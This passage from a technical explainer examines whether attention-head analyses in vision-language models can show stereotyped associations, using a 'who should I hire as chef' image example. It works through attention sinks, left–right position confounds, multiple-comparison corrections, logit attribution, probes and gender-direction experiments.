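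A head scores 0.75 on a four-digit number if its largest weight is in the right place for three of the digits. To count as an OCR head, a head had to score above 0.1 in at least 120 of 1,200 trials and average above 0.1 across all 1,200.

Baek and colleagues compared these heads with retrieval heads, which copy words from ordinary text, and found little overlap. In Qwen2-VL-7B, only 35% of all the heads in either group were in both, and in InternVL2-8B only 13% were. If identity works in a similar way, the two readings of "focus on the token 'man'" may pick out mostly different heads, with one set attending to the word "man" in the answer options and the other to the man's picture.

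Masking experiments showed that the OCR score identifies heads that help the model answer questions about scanned documents. Masking the top 20 OCR heads lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score on these questions from 76.3 to 59.7, while masking 20 random heads lowered it only to 75.1. Masking just five OCR heads also had a small effect, lowering the score to 74.1. On Natural Questions, a text-only test, masking the 20 OCR heads lowered the score only from 58.0 to 56.8, while masking 20 retrieval heads lowered it to 36.4.

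Attention was a good guide to which heads mattered in this case. But when a model copies a number from a picture, the number's location is known, so we can check whether a head attends to it. This check isn't possible for the picture of two cooks, because no part of it shows whom to hire.

### Choosing heads by their effect on a word

Wahba and colleagues' method, WISH, ranks heads by an estimate of how much the model's score for a word (its logit) would fall if the head could not attend to the image. They compute the logit right after the head's layer by applying the decoder's final normalisation and vocabulary matrix at that point. They take the attention weights from the row of the attention matrix that produces the word.

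Blocking a set of patches R gives them zero weight. The softmax then shares their former weight among the remaining tokens in proportion to what each already had. Let g(j) be the rate at which the word's logit rises as the weight on token j increases, and let ḡ be the average of g over all tokens, weighted by attention. The estimated fall in the logit is:

fall ≈ [sum of a(j) × (g(j) − ḡ) over every j in R] / (1 − mass(R))

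To score a head, WISH includes in R only the image patches that support the word, meaning those where g(j) is above the average.

Suppose one head puts 0.30 of its attention on such patches, each with a g 0.1 above the average. Its score is 0.30 × 0.1 / 0.70, or about 0.04. Another head puts 0.05 of its attention on them, but their g is 2 above the average, so its score is 0.05 × 2 / 0.95, or about 0.11. The second head ranks higher with a sixth of the attention because what it passes on affects the word more.

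Wahba and colleagues tested the ranking by blocking the chosen heads' attention to the picture. Depending on the model, the log-probability of object words fell by 0.21 to 0.88 on one set of photographs and by 0.53 to 1.75 on another. A fall of 0.88 cuts a probability by more than half. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04.

They also tried other ways of choosing the same number of heads. The best of these, which compares how sensitive the word is to a head's attention to the image and to the text, achieved 69% and 66% of WISH's effect on the two sets. Choosing heads by total attention to the image achieved at most 37%, as did choosing them by attention inside the object's true outline, which is the same kind of measurement as the attention mass on the man's patches.

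WISH has an advantage in this comparison because it estimates nearly what the test measures. The weak result for attention inside the outline is more informative, because that measure used the object's exact location and still missed most of the effect. However, the test covered only the row that produces the word. Zhang and colleagues found that in LLaVA, information from the picture mostly reaches the answer through the words of the question, so heads that matter earlier in the sequence could rank low.

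Wahba and colleagues studied the names of objects in photographs, such as "sheep", which have little to do with stereotypes. If WISH were applied unchanged to the chef question, it would pick heads that raise the score of "man", including those that raise "woman" just as much and so don't affect the choice between them. The stereotype effect would be a better target, because it would exclude heads that matter equally for "chef" and for a neutral role.

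## Differences in attention that identity does not cause

The second premise of the chef argument is that if a head puts more attention on the man than on the woman, it does so because of their genders. The difference could also come from where the two people stand, what they are wearing, or the head's tendency to attend to certain patches regardless of what they show.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so surplus attention must still go to some token. In language models, this is usually the first token in the sequence. Its value vector is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten vision-language models. In the seven whose layers all attend to the whole sequence, one text token received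 40% to 65% of the attention from the question's tokens.

Image tokens can be sinks too. *See What You Are Told* (Kang et al., 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the same few irrelevant patches whether the word was "knife" or "cup". The start token has extreme values in two of the residual stream's 4,096 entries, and these patches had extreme values in one or both of the same entries. Hiding the sink patches from the text barely changed the model's scores, while hiding the same number of random image tokens lowered them considerably.

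So a bright patch on an attention map may have almost no effect on the answer. Most attention sinks lie in the background, but in two sets of labelled photographs 6.3% and 9.5% of them lay on objects. Two people cooking side by side fill much of the picture, which leaves less background for sinks to fall on.

Even one sink on a person could noticeably raise that person's total attention. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan et al., 2025) found that sinks of this kind in LLaVA received about eight times as much attention as an ordinary image token. In the earlier example of a head that puts 0.24 of its attention on 576 patches, an average patch gets about 0.0004. At eight times that, a sink on the man's sleeve would get about 0.0033, adding roughly 0.003 to his total. This is a quarter of the 0.012 gap between him and the woman.

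Zhang, Martin and colleagues traced image sinks to their keys. An image sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink, so queries that match one also match the other. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%. The image itself did not change, so an attention map can show high attention on a man's face for reasons unrelated to his face.

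The share of image attention that goes to sinks depends heavily on the language model. In the most affected layer, it was 2% in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same vision encoder but a different language model. In a small Gemma 4 model, it was 81%. The ten models did not include LLaVA or Llama 3.2.

### Regions that stay bright whatever the question

In July 2026, Jiao, Zhu and colleagues argued in *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* that sinks are part of a broader pattern. They gave a model the sentence "There is a __ in this image" with different words in the blank, and the same areas of the picture kept receiving high attention. They hypothesize that small asymmetries in how models encode position grow during training.

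One of the models they examined was LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6), the model in the appendix of the chef study. The pattern was strongest in its first two layers, far from layer 32. But *SAGE* (2026) reports that attention settles on stable image regions in both early and late decoder layers, and that attention in the middle layers depends more on the prompt. Lee and colleagues found a similarly fixed pattern in the cross-attention layers of Llama 3.2 Vision. So whichever model produced the chef maps, the bright areas might look much the same if the question were about the saucepans instead.

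### What the corrections remove

The simplest correction is to drop the start token from the attention map. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) averaged the attention of LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B over its heads, set the start token's column to zero and rescaled each row to sum to 1. This works reasonably well for an average, but for single heads it discards important information about how much attention each head gave the start token, as an example with two made-up heads illustrates.

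| | Start token | Man | Woman | Contrast | Contrast after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

After the correction, the heads look identical, although head B put nine times as much attention on the two people. A study that compares heads should therefore also report the original masses.

Rescaling also leaves the ratio of attention to the man and to the woman unchanged, so it can't remove a distortion in that ratio. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) reports that the keys of ordinary image and question tokens also have components along the direction of the sink's key, and that shrinking these components changed how attention was divided among those tokens. Some of the extra attention to the man could come from such a component, and it would remain after the start token's column was removed.

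Masking the image sinks removes the bright specks, but some sinks carry information. Luo and colleagues separated sinks that arise in the decoder from sinks that come from the vision encoder. They translated the encoder's sinks into words for 300 pictures of people, and the words were strongly associated with "person". Masking these sinks could therefore discard information about the people a study is comparing. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) differs from Luo and colleagues on how much attention the encoder's sinks get, and reports that the decoder largely disregards them. It also reports that the decoder's own sinks are nearly identical across pictures, so masking those should lose little information about the person in any one picture.

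Zhang, Martin and colleagues edited the image sinks' keys but not their values. In four models, the freed attention went back to the text sink and accuracy changed by at most three points. The most-attended patch never lay on the object the question was about before the edit, but it did in 16% to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model. The edit failed on Gemma 4, which does use the content of its image sinks. Its output changed and its attention map stayed cluttered.

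Kang and colleagues instead moved 60% of the sinks' attention to the other image tokens, in proportion to the attention each already had. If neither the man nor the woman has a sink on them, this widens the gap in attention between them but leaves the ratio unchanged. The method is meant to improve the model's answers, but it did so only when applied to selected heads. When they applied it to every head, the model could not answer. They also left out the last layer, layer 32, because researchers consider its role specialised, so their results provide little evidence about it.

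Jiao and colleagues subtracted the average attention that each patch receives from all the text tokens. Their full method raised accuracy from 76.7% to 85.2% on a test of whether LLaVA-1.5 reports objects that aren't in the picture. But they warn that plain subtraction can erase real signal when several words refer to the same patch, as in "a red silk skirt", and that rescaling afterwards can amplify noise. To reduce these risks, they subtract more from patches with unusual internal vectors and restore attention only where the remaining map is concentrated. The first risk is serious for the chef question, which is about people from its first word. If "who", "hire" and "chef" all attend to the man, that attention becomes part of the average and is subtracted.

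Merlo and colleagues subtracted an average over pictures from the vision encoder's attention maps. This removes whatever all the pictures have in common. If the man stood on the left in every picture, it would remove some of the attention to him along with any preference for the left.

### Swapping sides

*VIGNETTE* could have this problem because each pair of identities appears in only one left–right order per activity. The image counts show this. Ten ability identities make 45 pairs, and 45 pairs times 75 activities is 3,375, which is the number of same-activity images that Raj and colleagues list for that category among men. The counts for the other categories match the same calculation.

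Models treat the left and right sides of an image differently. In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) joined 50 pairs of photographs side by side, in both orders, and asked two models to describe the result. Both models described the left photograph first 97% of the time, even though one of them had extra training in Arabic, which runs from right to left. This is a good reason to check attention weights, which the order of a description doesn't measure.

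The check is to show the same two people in both orders. Suppose a head gives these attention masses:

| | Left person | Right person | Man minus woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | man, 0.030 | woman, 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Swapped picture | woman, 0.027 | man, 0.021 | −0.006 |

Averaging the last column cancels the effect of side, because the man is on the left once and on the right once:

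identity = (0.012 − 0.006) / 2 = 0.003

Averaging left minus right cancels the effect of identity in the same way:

side = (0.012 + 0.006) / 2 = 0.009

So three quarters of the original gap of 0.012 came from the man's position, and only 0.003 came from the man himself.

This assumes that the effects of side and identity add up. Ratios may be more natural, because under softmax, adding to a score multiplies the weight. Side still matters much more than identity on that scale, with the left person getting about 46% more attention than the right person and the man about 14% more than the woman.

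### Size, clothing and lighting

The 0.003 may still not be due to gender. Swapping the two halves of the picture also moves the man's apron, his height and the light on his face, so "identity" here covers everything that differs between this man and this woman. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of accidents such as a badly lit face, but it doesn't help if the image generator tends to draw men larger or dresses them differently.

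Differences in attention like those Merlo and colleagues found could be mistaken for effects of identity. When they replaced objects in photographs with others that fitted the scene more or less well, LLaVA-OneVision attended more to objects that were out of place. It also tended to attend more to an object with moderate visual noise on it, at least when it then named the object correctly. Their photographs contained no people, so these results may not carry over to pictures of people.

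If it does carry over, a model that associates kitchens with women might attend more to a man in a kitchen because he is unexpected there. More attention to the man therefore does not necessarily mean that the model associates chefs with men.

Editing the pictures to swap only the two people's genders would deal with this. Both people need editing, even if one keeps the same gender. When Merlo and colleagues replaced an object with another of the same kind, the new object drew slightly more attention than the original, possibly because of traces left by the editing.

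### Why a neutral question is still necessary

If the 0.003 difference remains after these checks, the head attends slightly more to men than to women, but it might do so for any question about people. To connect the difference to chefs, the researcher has to ask "Who should I hire as an employee?" about the same pictures, in both orders.

If the identity difference is 0.003 for both "chef" and "employee", the word "chef" has no effect on it. If it is 0.001 for "employee", then 0.002 of the difference for "chef" depends on the role, and only that part could reflect a stereotype about chefs.

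The neutral question also helps with the other confounds. The image tokens' keys and values are the same for both questions, so an attention sink on the man's sleeve, or a preference for the left side, largely cancels if it affects both questions equally. Clothing may not cancel, because "chef" could draw attention to a chef's hat when "employee" does not, so a study needs the edited pictures as well as the neutral question.

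### Order, frequency and tokenisation of the words

If the claim is that heads attend to the word "man" among the answer options, the order of the options is another confound. When the options are "man, woman", the second word is closer to the answer, and its vector can include information from the first. Raj and colleagues shuffled the options when they counted answers, which averages out much of this effect over many questions. An attention map shows only one order, so the comparison needs a map for each order.

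Words also differ in frequency and in their other meanings. Unlike "woman", "man" can refer to humanity in general or serve as an exclamation. A head that responds to such differences would attend to the two words differently even in a sentence that has nothing to do with hiring. Using several pairs, such as "male" and "female" or "gentleman" and "lady", makes the result less likely to depend on one word.

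Tokenisation matters more for other identities. If a model splits "Zoroastrian" into four tokens and keeps "Hindu" as one, the longer word can receive attention at four positions. If each of its tokens gets a weight of 0.004 and "Hindu" gets 0.008, "Zoroastrian" receives twice as much attention by total mass but half as much by mean weight. Comparing words with the same number of tokens avoids this problem.

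Raj and colleagues' test removes the identity words by using "the left person" and "the right person" as the options. Many groups' selection rates hardly changed, while others shifted a lot or reversed, and a few changed by extreme amounts.

Raj and colleagues suggest that either the identity words or confusion between left and right could be responsible. Some evidence makes the second explanation plausible. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports an experiment that mirrored the position codes in the vision encoder. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B, 77% to 89% of left–right answers flipped, so these models were mostly using position. In the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 53% of the answers didn't flip and matched the model's answers for a blank grey image, which fits its general tendency to answer "left".

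Raj and colleagues tested different models, but a tendency like this would badly distort their comparison. If a model always answered "the left person", each group's selection rate would be the share of pictures in which its member stood on the left. With one order per pair, that share could be close to 0 or 100% for some groups, producing reversals and outliers without any association. Raj and colleagues write that the shifts reinforce their finding that the model's associations vary between identities. That claim is too strong, because their second explanation would also produce shifts. Showing every pair in both orders would help separate the two explanations.

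For the chef picture, a useful check on the heads would be to identify people in the answer options by position instead of with words like "man". A head that attends to the option word "man" would then have no such word to attend to. If a head still favoured the man's image region, the identity words in the options could not be the reason.

### Choosing among 1,024 heads

The remaining explanation is chance. About 51 of LLaVA-1.6-7B's 1,024 heads would pass a test at the 5% threshold even if none of them responded to gender.

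Finding several false positives in the same layer would not be surprising either. If the tests were independent, a given layer would have a 7% chance of containing four or more. With 32 layers, the chance that at least one layer does is about 91%. These figures are only a rough guide, because heads share inputs and are therefore not independent. Raj and colleagues' appendix also describes early and middle layers, so a correction should count all the heads they could have picked, which is far more than the 32 in layer 32.

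The easiest remedy is to choose heads on one set of pictures and test them on another. Of 51 heads that passed by luck, probably only one or two would pass again with a difference in the same direction. The new pictures should show different people in different kitchens, because otherwise the same chance differences between pictures could recur.

Permuting the identity labels takes more work but accounts for the dependence between heads. The researcher first calculates the identity difference for each pair of people, averaged over both orders. The researcher then swaps the labels "man" and "woman" in a random selection of pairs, which reverses the sign of those pairs' differences in every head at once. The researcher averages the differences over all pairs and records the largest average among the 1,024 heads, ignoring its sign. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the maximum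 tends to be when identity has no effect. To count as real, a head's difference under the original labels should be larger than 95% of these maximums, again ignoring its sign.

The usual alternative is to tighten the threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives about 0.005% per head. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it can miss weak effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. It would suit a first search for candidates, which the researcher could then test on new pictures.

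These remedies all address chance but not confounds. If the man is on the left in every picture, a head that attends more to the left will show the same effect on the new pictures and exceed any corrected threshold.

They also need more than one picture. With a single pair of people, the labels can be assigned in only two ways, and both give the same largest difference, so the permutation test can never reach significance. At least six pairs are needed for a p-value below 5%, and many more to detect a small effect reliably. *VIGNETTE* already has 75 pictures of a man and a woman doing the same thing, and swapping the two halves of each would be easy.

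## What a head passes on, and what its output encodes

Even if a head passes all these checks and does attend more to the man because he is a man, it could still pass on nothing about his gender. Attention weights determine how much of each token's content a head copies, not what that content is. The third premise of the chef argument, that the heads pass on information about identity, therefore needs separate evidence.

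### Weight times content

A head multiplies its weighted average of the values by the output matrix W. Multiplying each value by W first gives the same result:

f(j) = v(j) W

output(i) = a(i, 1) f(1) + … + a(i, i) f(i)

Each token adds its own vector, f(j), scaled by its attention weight. A token with a large weight therefore adds almost nothing if its vector is close to zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each token adds:

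norm-weighted attention(i, j) = a(i, j) × length of f(j)

Kobayashi and colleagues tried this on BERT, an early text-only model with 144 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi's team found that these tokens added little, because the heads tended to give them larger weights when their vectors were shorter. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words.

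Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they received about the same attention. If a vision-language model's decoder works similarly, a head that attends equally to "Hindu" and "Zoroastrian" could pass on more from "Zoroastrian", the rarer word.

A vector's length does not indicate its direction. A head could write a long vector about the man's apron that doesn't affect whether the model answers "man" or "woman". Long vectors from different tokens can also point in opposite directions and cancel, which a table of lengths would not show.

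### From content to the choice of word

Direct logit attribution measures only the part of a head's output that favours one answer over another. In the vocabulary matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits, each word has its own vector. Let u be the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". Through one head, token j then contributes this much to the logit difference D:

c(i, j) = a(i, j) × (f(j) · u) / σ

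Here i is the position that produces the identity word, and σ is the scaling factor of the final normalisation, fixed at its value in that run. The table shows a made-up head.

| Token | Attention weight | Worth to D per unit of attention | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Patch of the man's face | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.100 |
| Everything else | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

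The start token gets twelve times as much attention as the man's face but contributes about a seventeenth as much. The head's total contribution is 0.106, nearly all of it from the face.

To test for a stereotype, the researcher has to repeat the calculation with "employee" in place of "chef". If the total is then 0.100, only 0.006 of the head's contribution depends on the role.

Direct logit attribution leaves out the effects a head has through later parts of the decoder. For example, a head in layer 10 might add information about the man to the vector at the word "chef", and later heads might copy it to the position that produces the answer. The layer-10 head's direct contribution would be zero, because it wrote nothing at that position.

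This is a much smaller problem for a head in the last layer, because only that layer's own feed-forward block can still use its output. So if the four heads in the chef study are LLaVA's, direct logit attribution would be a nearly complete test of them, and it would take little compute and not require changing the model.

How much the method misses in earlier layers depends on the route that image information takes. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that in LLaVA this information reached the answer mostly through the question's words. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B named the main object in a photograph, the information that mattered went straight to the last few tokens of the prompt, which mark the start of the model's turn. Almost none of it went to the question's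 words.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues always asked the same general question, while Zhang, Yadav and colleagues asked about particular objects, which the model first had to find. Kim and colleagues also traced the route using only the most important heads, which could leave out earlier steps. The chef question mentions no particular object but requires comparing two people, so it is hard to guess which route applies.

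The same study compared how much heads attended to the image with how much they contributed to the answer in ten vision-language models. To estimate the contributions, Kim and colleagues repeatedly blocked image information in random groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the answer's logit. A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed very little to the answer.

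The study averaged attention over all the text tokens, so measuring it only where the answer begins might work better. Attention also predicted the contribution of patches better than that of heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between a patch's attention and its contribution was 0.70, though many patches with high attention were unimportant. These results concern naming objects, but a study of stereotypes that ranks heads by attention has the same problem.

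### What relevancy maps add and leave out

A relevancy map, the kind of overlay that LVLM-Interpret produces, tries to include indirect routes. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, gave the standard formulas. For each attention weight A in a layer, the method calculates the gradient G, the rate at which the chosen word's score y rises as that weight increases. It multiplies the two, replaces negative results with zero and averages over the layer's heads:

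G = ∂y / ∂A

Ā = average over heads of max(0, G × A)

A table of relevance scores R starts with each token relevant only to itself. Going up through the layers, the method updates the whole table:

R ← R + Ā R

Suppose that in layer 10 the word "chef" draws on the man's face with a score of 0.1, and in layer 20 the last position draws on "chef" with a score of 0.2. Multiplying the scores gives the face a relevance of 0.02 to the answer, even if the last position never attends to the face directly. If image information mostly travels through the question's words, this method has a big advantage over a map of the last position's attention.

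Setting negative values to zero can make the map misleading. If a patch raises the score of "man" by 0.1 through one head and lowers it by 0.3 through another, its net effect is −0.2. The map shows 0.05, the average of 0.1 and 0, so the patch appears to raise the score.

Because the map averages over heads, it can't support a claim about four particular heads. A map for "man" also highlights patches that raise the logits of "man" and "woman" equally, unless the researcher uses the logit difference D as the score.

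Another problem is that the gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone, although a head's weights must sum to 1. If all the tokens a head attends to have the same effect per unit of attention, moving attention between them changes nothing, yet the gradient can make them all appear relevant. WISH, the head-ranking method described earlier, avoids this by subtracting the average.

### Reading a head's output as words

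Another approach is to look at which words a head's output resembles. The logit lens does this by multiplying an internal vector by the vocabulary matrix, as if that vector were the final one, and listing the highest-scoring words. When Kim and colleagues applied it to the heads that contributed most, some of the lists clearly matched the object in the photograph.

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) extends the logit lens to many inputs at once with a technique called matching pursuit. The method collects a head's outputs and finds the word whose vector overlaps most with them in total, ignoring sign. It then fits the outputs as closely as possible using the vectors of all the words chosen so far, subtracts the fit, and repeats the search on what is left. For a single input, the first step is equivalent to the logit lens.

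They ran this on Mistral-7B, a text-only model, with trivia questions as input. One head in layer 24 gave "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". Another gave the names of months. The first head evidently deals with nationality, which is a kind of identity, but the list doesn't connect any nationality with a trait or a job.

To find the heads most relevant to a concept, Basile and colleagues restrict matching pursuit to words for that concept and rank heads by how much of the variation in their outputs those words explain. They test the ranking by reversing the sign of the chosen heads' outputs. In Mistral-7B, reversing eight heads chosen for country names (0.8% of the total) noticeably lowered scores on questions whose answer was a country, and lowered other scores less. Reversing random heads made no significant difference. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens lowered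 both sets of scores about equally, so matching pursuit was better at finding heads specific to countries.

The method also worked in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model. Reversing 16 heads chosen for colour words removed nearly all of those words from its photo captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. For example, "a pink sweater" became "a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 colour heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60%. The results were similar for words about sentiment and quantity.

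This is much better evidence that a head passes on information about colour than an attention map is. But reversing a head's output reverses its effect rather than removing it, so the test can exaggerate the head's normal effect.

A researcher could use the same method with lists of words for men and women. To separate stereotyping from ordinary gender recognition, they would have to show that the chosen heads' outputs change between "chef" and "employee".

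For LLaVA, Basile and colleagues averaged each head's output over the image positions. If the image comes before the question, the outputs at those positions are the same whichever role the question names. A study of the chef question would therefore need outputs from the question's words or from the position that produces the answer.

### Probes and Shapley values

A probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples, such as stereotypical and ordinary sentences, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a list of words. But when a probe uses the output of many heads, it is hard to tell how much each head contributes to its accuracy. To measure this, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) used Shapley values in *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing the result of joint work among the contributors.

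They start with every head masked and switch the heads on one at a time in a random order, recording how much each one changes the classifier's accuracy. A head's Shapley value is its average change over many orders:

Shapley(h) = average of [accuracy with h and the heads before it − accuracy with only the heads before it]

Suppose a classifier scores 50% with no heads and 70% with head A, head B or both. Removing either head alone doesn't change the score, so both seem useless. Shapley values average each head's contribution over every order in which the heads can be added. The head added first gets 20 points and the other gets none, so each averages 10.

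Ma and colleagues studied six text-only models, including BERT. About 15% to 30% of the heads, which would be 22 to 43 heads in BERT, accounted for most of the models' ability to detect stereotypical sentences. Removing the highest-ranked heads lowered detection accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked ones had little effect or improved it. They concluded that a small subset of heads is mainly responsible for encoding stereotypes, and proposed pruning those heads to reduce bias.

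Detecting stereotypes is different from having them. A model that helps moderators find stereotypical posts must detect stereotypes well, but it could still treat everyone equally. Ma and colleagues report that the heads used for detection also tend to favour stereotypical wording, which would connect detecting stereotypes with having them.

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) tested this connection in two text-only decoders, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. The probe took the heads' outputs for a stereotypical sentence and an anti-stereotypical one, in random order, and predicted which was which. After ranking the heads by Shapley value, D'Souza ranked the individual numbers in the outputs of the top 10%. Removing about 5% of the numbers reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

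D'Souza then set the top-ranked numbers to zero while the models ran. The stereotype score in the table is the percentage of sentence pairs for which the model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no preference.

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Probe accuracy without the top-ranked numbers | about 50% | about 50% |
| Model's stereotype score | 55.97 | 58.22 |
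| Stereotype score without the top-ranked numbers | 55.85 | 57.68 |

The probe stopped working, but the models' preferences barely changed. The distance from 50 fell by about 2% in GPT-2 and 7% in Llama. D'Souza suggests that the same information reaches the output by many parallel routes, so blocking a few makes little difference.

D'Souza found that a probe on GPT-2's input embeddings, which represent the words before any head has run, also reached 73%. So the choice of words was enough to identify many stereotypical sentences, and the heads may simply have been passing along information about those words.

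### Readable is different from used

A probe can find information that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose a head writes 1 into one entry of the residual stream for a man and −1 for a woman, but every later component multiplies that entry by zero. A probe could identify the person's gender perfectly, but changing the entry would have no effect on the answer. More realistically, the model might use the information for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she" later in the answer.

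In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) compared where stereotypes are readable in a model with where they affect its output. They used three text-only models and questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about six social categories, including age and disability. Each question's context made the correct answer clear. They added either that answer or the stereotyped one, and trained a probe on every layer to tell the two versions apart.

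In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes did best at layer 15, with an average score of 0.845 out of 1. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they peaked between layers 21 and 23, with scores of about 0.9. Probes trained on random labels did no better than chance, so the real probes did not succeed just by memorising.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues estimated each layer's influence on the output with attribution patching, a fast approximation of how much an answer would change if the layer's vectors came from a different input. The estimate was highest at the final layer in all three models. The gap between the two peaks was 36% of the model's depth in Qwen, 48% in Gemma and 53% in Llama.

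A late peak in influence is partly expected, because the residual stream after the final layer fully determines the answer. In Llama, the middle layers also had some influence, which was already detectable at layer 11, before the probes' peak. Still, the result shows that the layer where a probe works best can be a poor guide to where the model's answer is most sensitive.

They also removed features, which are patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's vectors. In Llama, 123 of the 139 features with a written description matched the social category the researchers had selected them for. But removing a selected feature could lower or raise measured bias. With one set of features for Llama, removing those selected for disability raised it on average. The similarity between a feature and its closest vocabulary word hardly predicted the effect. If heads behave in the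 same way, a head whose output decodes to "man" could push the answer in either direction or have no effect.

### Gender associations in the image tokens

The most direct evidence about gender in vision-language models comes from Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji's *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026). They studied the residual stream at the image tokens, where the outputs of many heads combine, so their results do not describe single heads. They used more than 800 generated pictures of people in 15 occupations, drawn without a face or with the face and body obscured. A human checker discarded any picture with visible signs of gender.

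Their measure is the Latent Association Leaning Score, or LALS. It starts with 21 words for each gender, such as "mother" and "father". At a given layer, it converts each image token's vector to the same space as the model's word vectors and finds the 20 nearest words on the list:

LALS(token, layer) = (female words − male words) / 20

A token with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores 0.4. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of its tokens with the strongest scores in either direction.

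Several checks suggest that the score measures gender. In a kitchen scene with a man and a woman, much like the chef picture, the male signal appeared on the man and the female signal on the woman. Ten pictures without people scored close to zero. Randomly shuffling the gender labels on the word list reduced the signal by 98%.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also trained a probe on pictures of people whose gender was visible, then applied it to the ambiguous pictures. The probe's results correlated moderately with LALS (0.52), so each measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

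Clothing colour had a large effect on the score. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male signal, and the female signal for a nurse was more than twice as strong when the scrubs were pink rather than blue. The score therefore reflects cultural associations as well as information about the person's body.

Three of the four models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing, while LLaVA sometimes did. But when they had to answer "male" or "female", they usually chose "male".

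| Occupation | Women among US workers | "Male" answers, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Chef | 26% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

All four models called every chef male, but they also called 98% of cleaners male. Most of the result for chefs could therefore come from a general preference for "male", like that of the imaginary model A at the start. Because the rate for chefs is already 100%, only the logit difference could show whether the picture of a chef strengthens that preference.

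The image tokens often leaned towards the opposite gender from the models' answers. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the models mostly answered "male", but the average image-token score was clearly female in the middle layers before falling sharply towards the end. For nurses and makeup artists, the female signal also weakened but remained. For occupations such as firefighter, the male signal lasted to the final layer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues never found image tokens leaning male when the answers were mostly "female".

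They describe the late layers as a filter that suppresses female associations before the model answers. But this suppression may not cause the male answers. Image tokens can affect the answer only when later heads attend to them, so a change in those tokens near the final layer has little or no opportunity to affect it. The preference for "male" could arise separately, at the position where the model produces the word.

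The middle layers do matter, according to an experiment in the paper's Appendix D. Marin-Llobet and colleagues calculated a gender direction d by subtracting the average vector for male words from the average for female words and scaling the result to length 1. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B, they removed this direction from every image token's vector h:

h ← h − (h · d) d

For four occupations that leaned female, LALS fell by roughly 60% to 90%. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. It stayed at zero for firefighters.

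Each occupation has only 20 pictures, so the change for librarians is two pictures. The paper reports no comparison with removing a random direction, so general disruption could have caused some of the decline.

A second experiment did include such a comparison. It added a female direction, this time calculated from pictures, to the image tokens in the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL, this raised "female" answers from about 22% to 100% across three occupations. In LLaVA-1.6, they reached about 97%. Adding a random vector of the same length changed little. Adding the female direction in late layers had no effect on the answers, which is consistent with the doubt about the filter. However, the vectors are longer in those layers, so an addition of the same size is relatively weaker.

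Together, the experiments are good evidence that gender information in the image tokens can affect the answer. They don't show which heads carry that information to the answer, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues also don't identify which heads or other components weaken the female signal in the late layers.

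## Whether an attention map explains the answer

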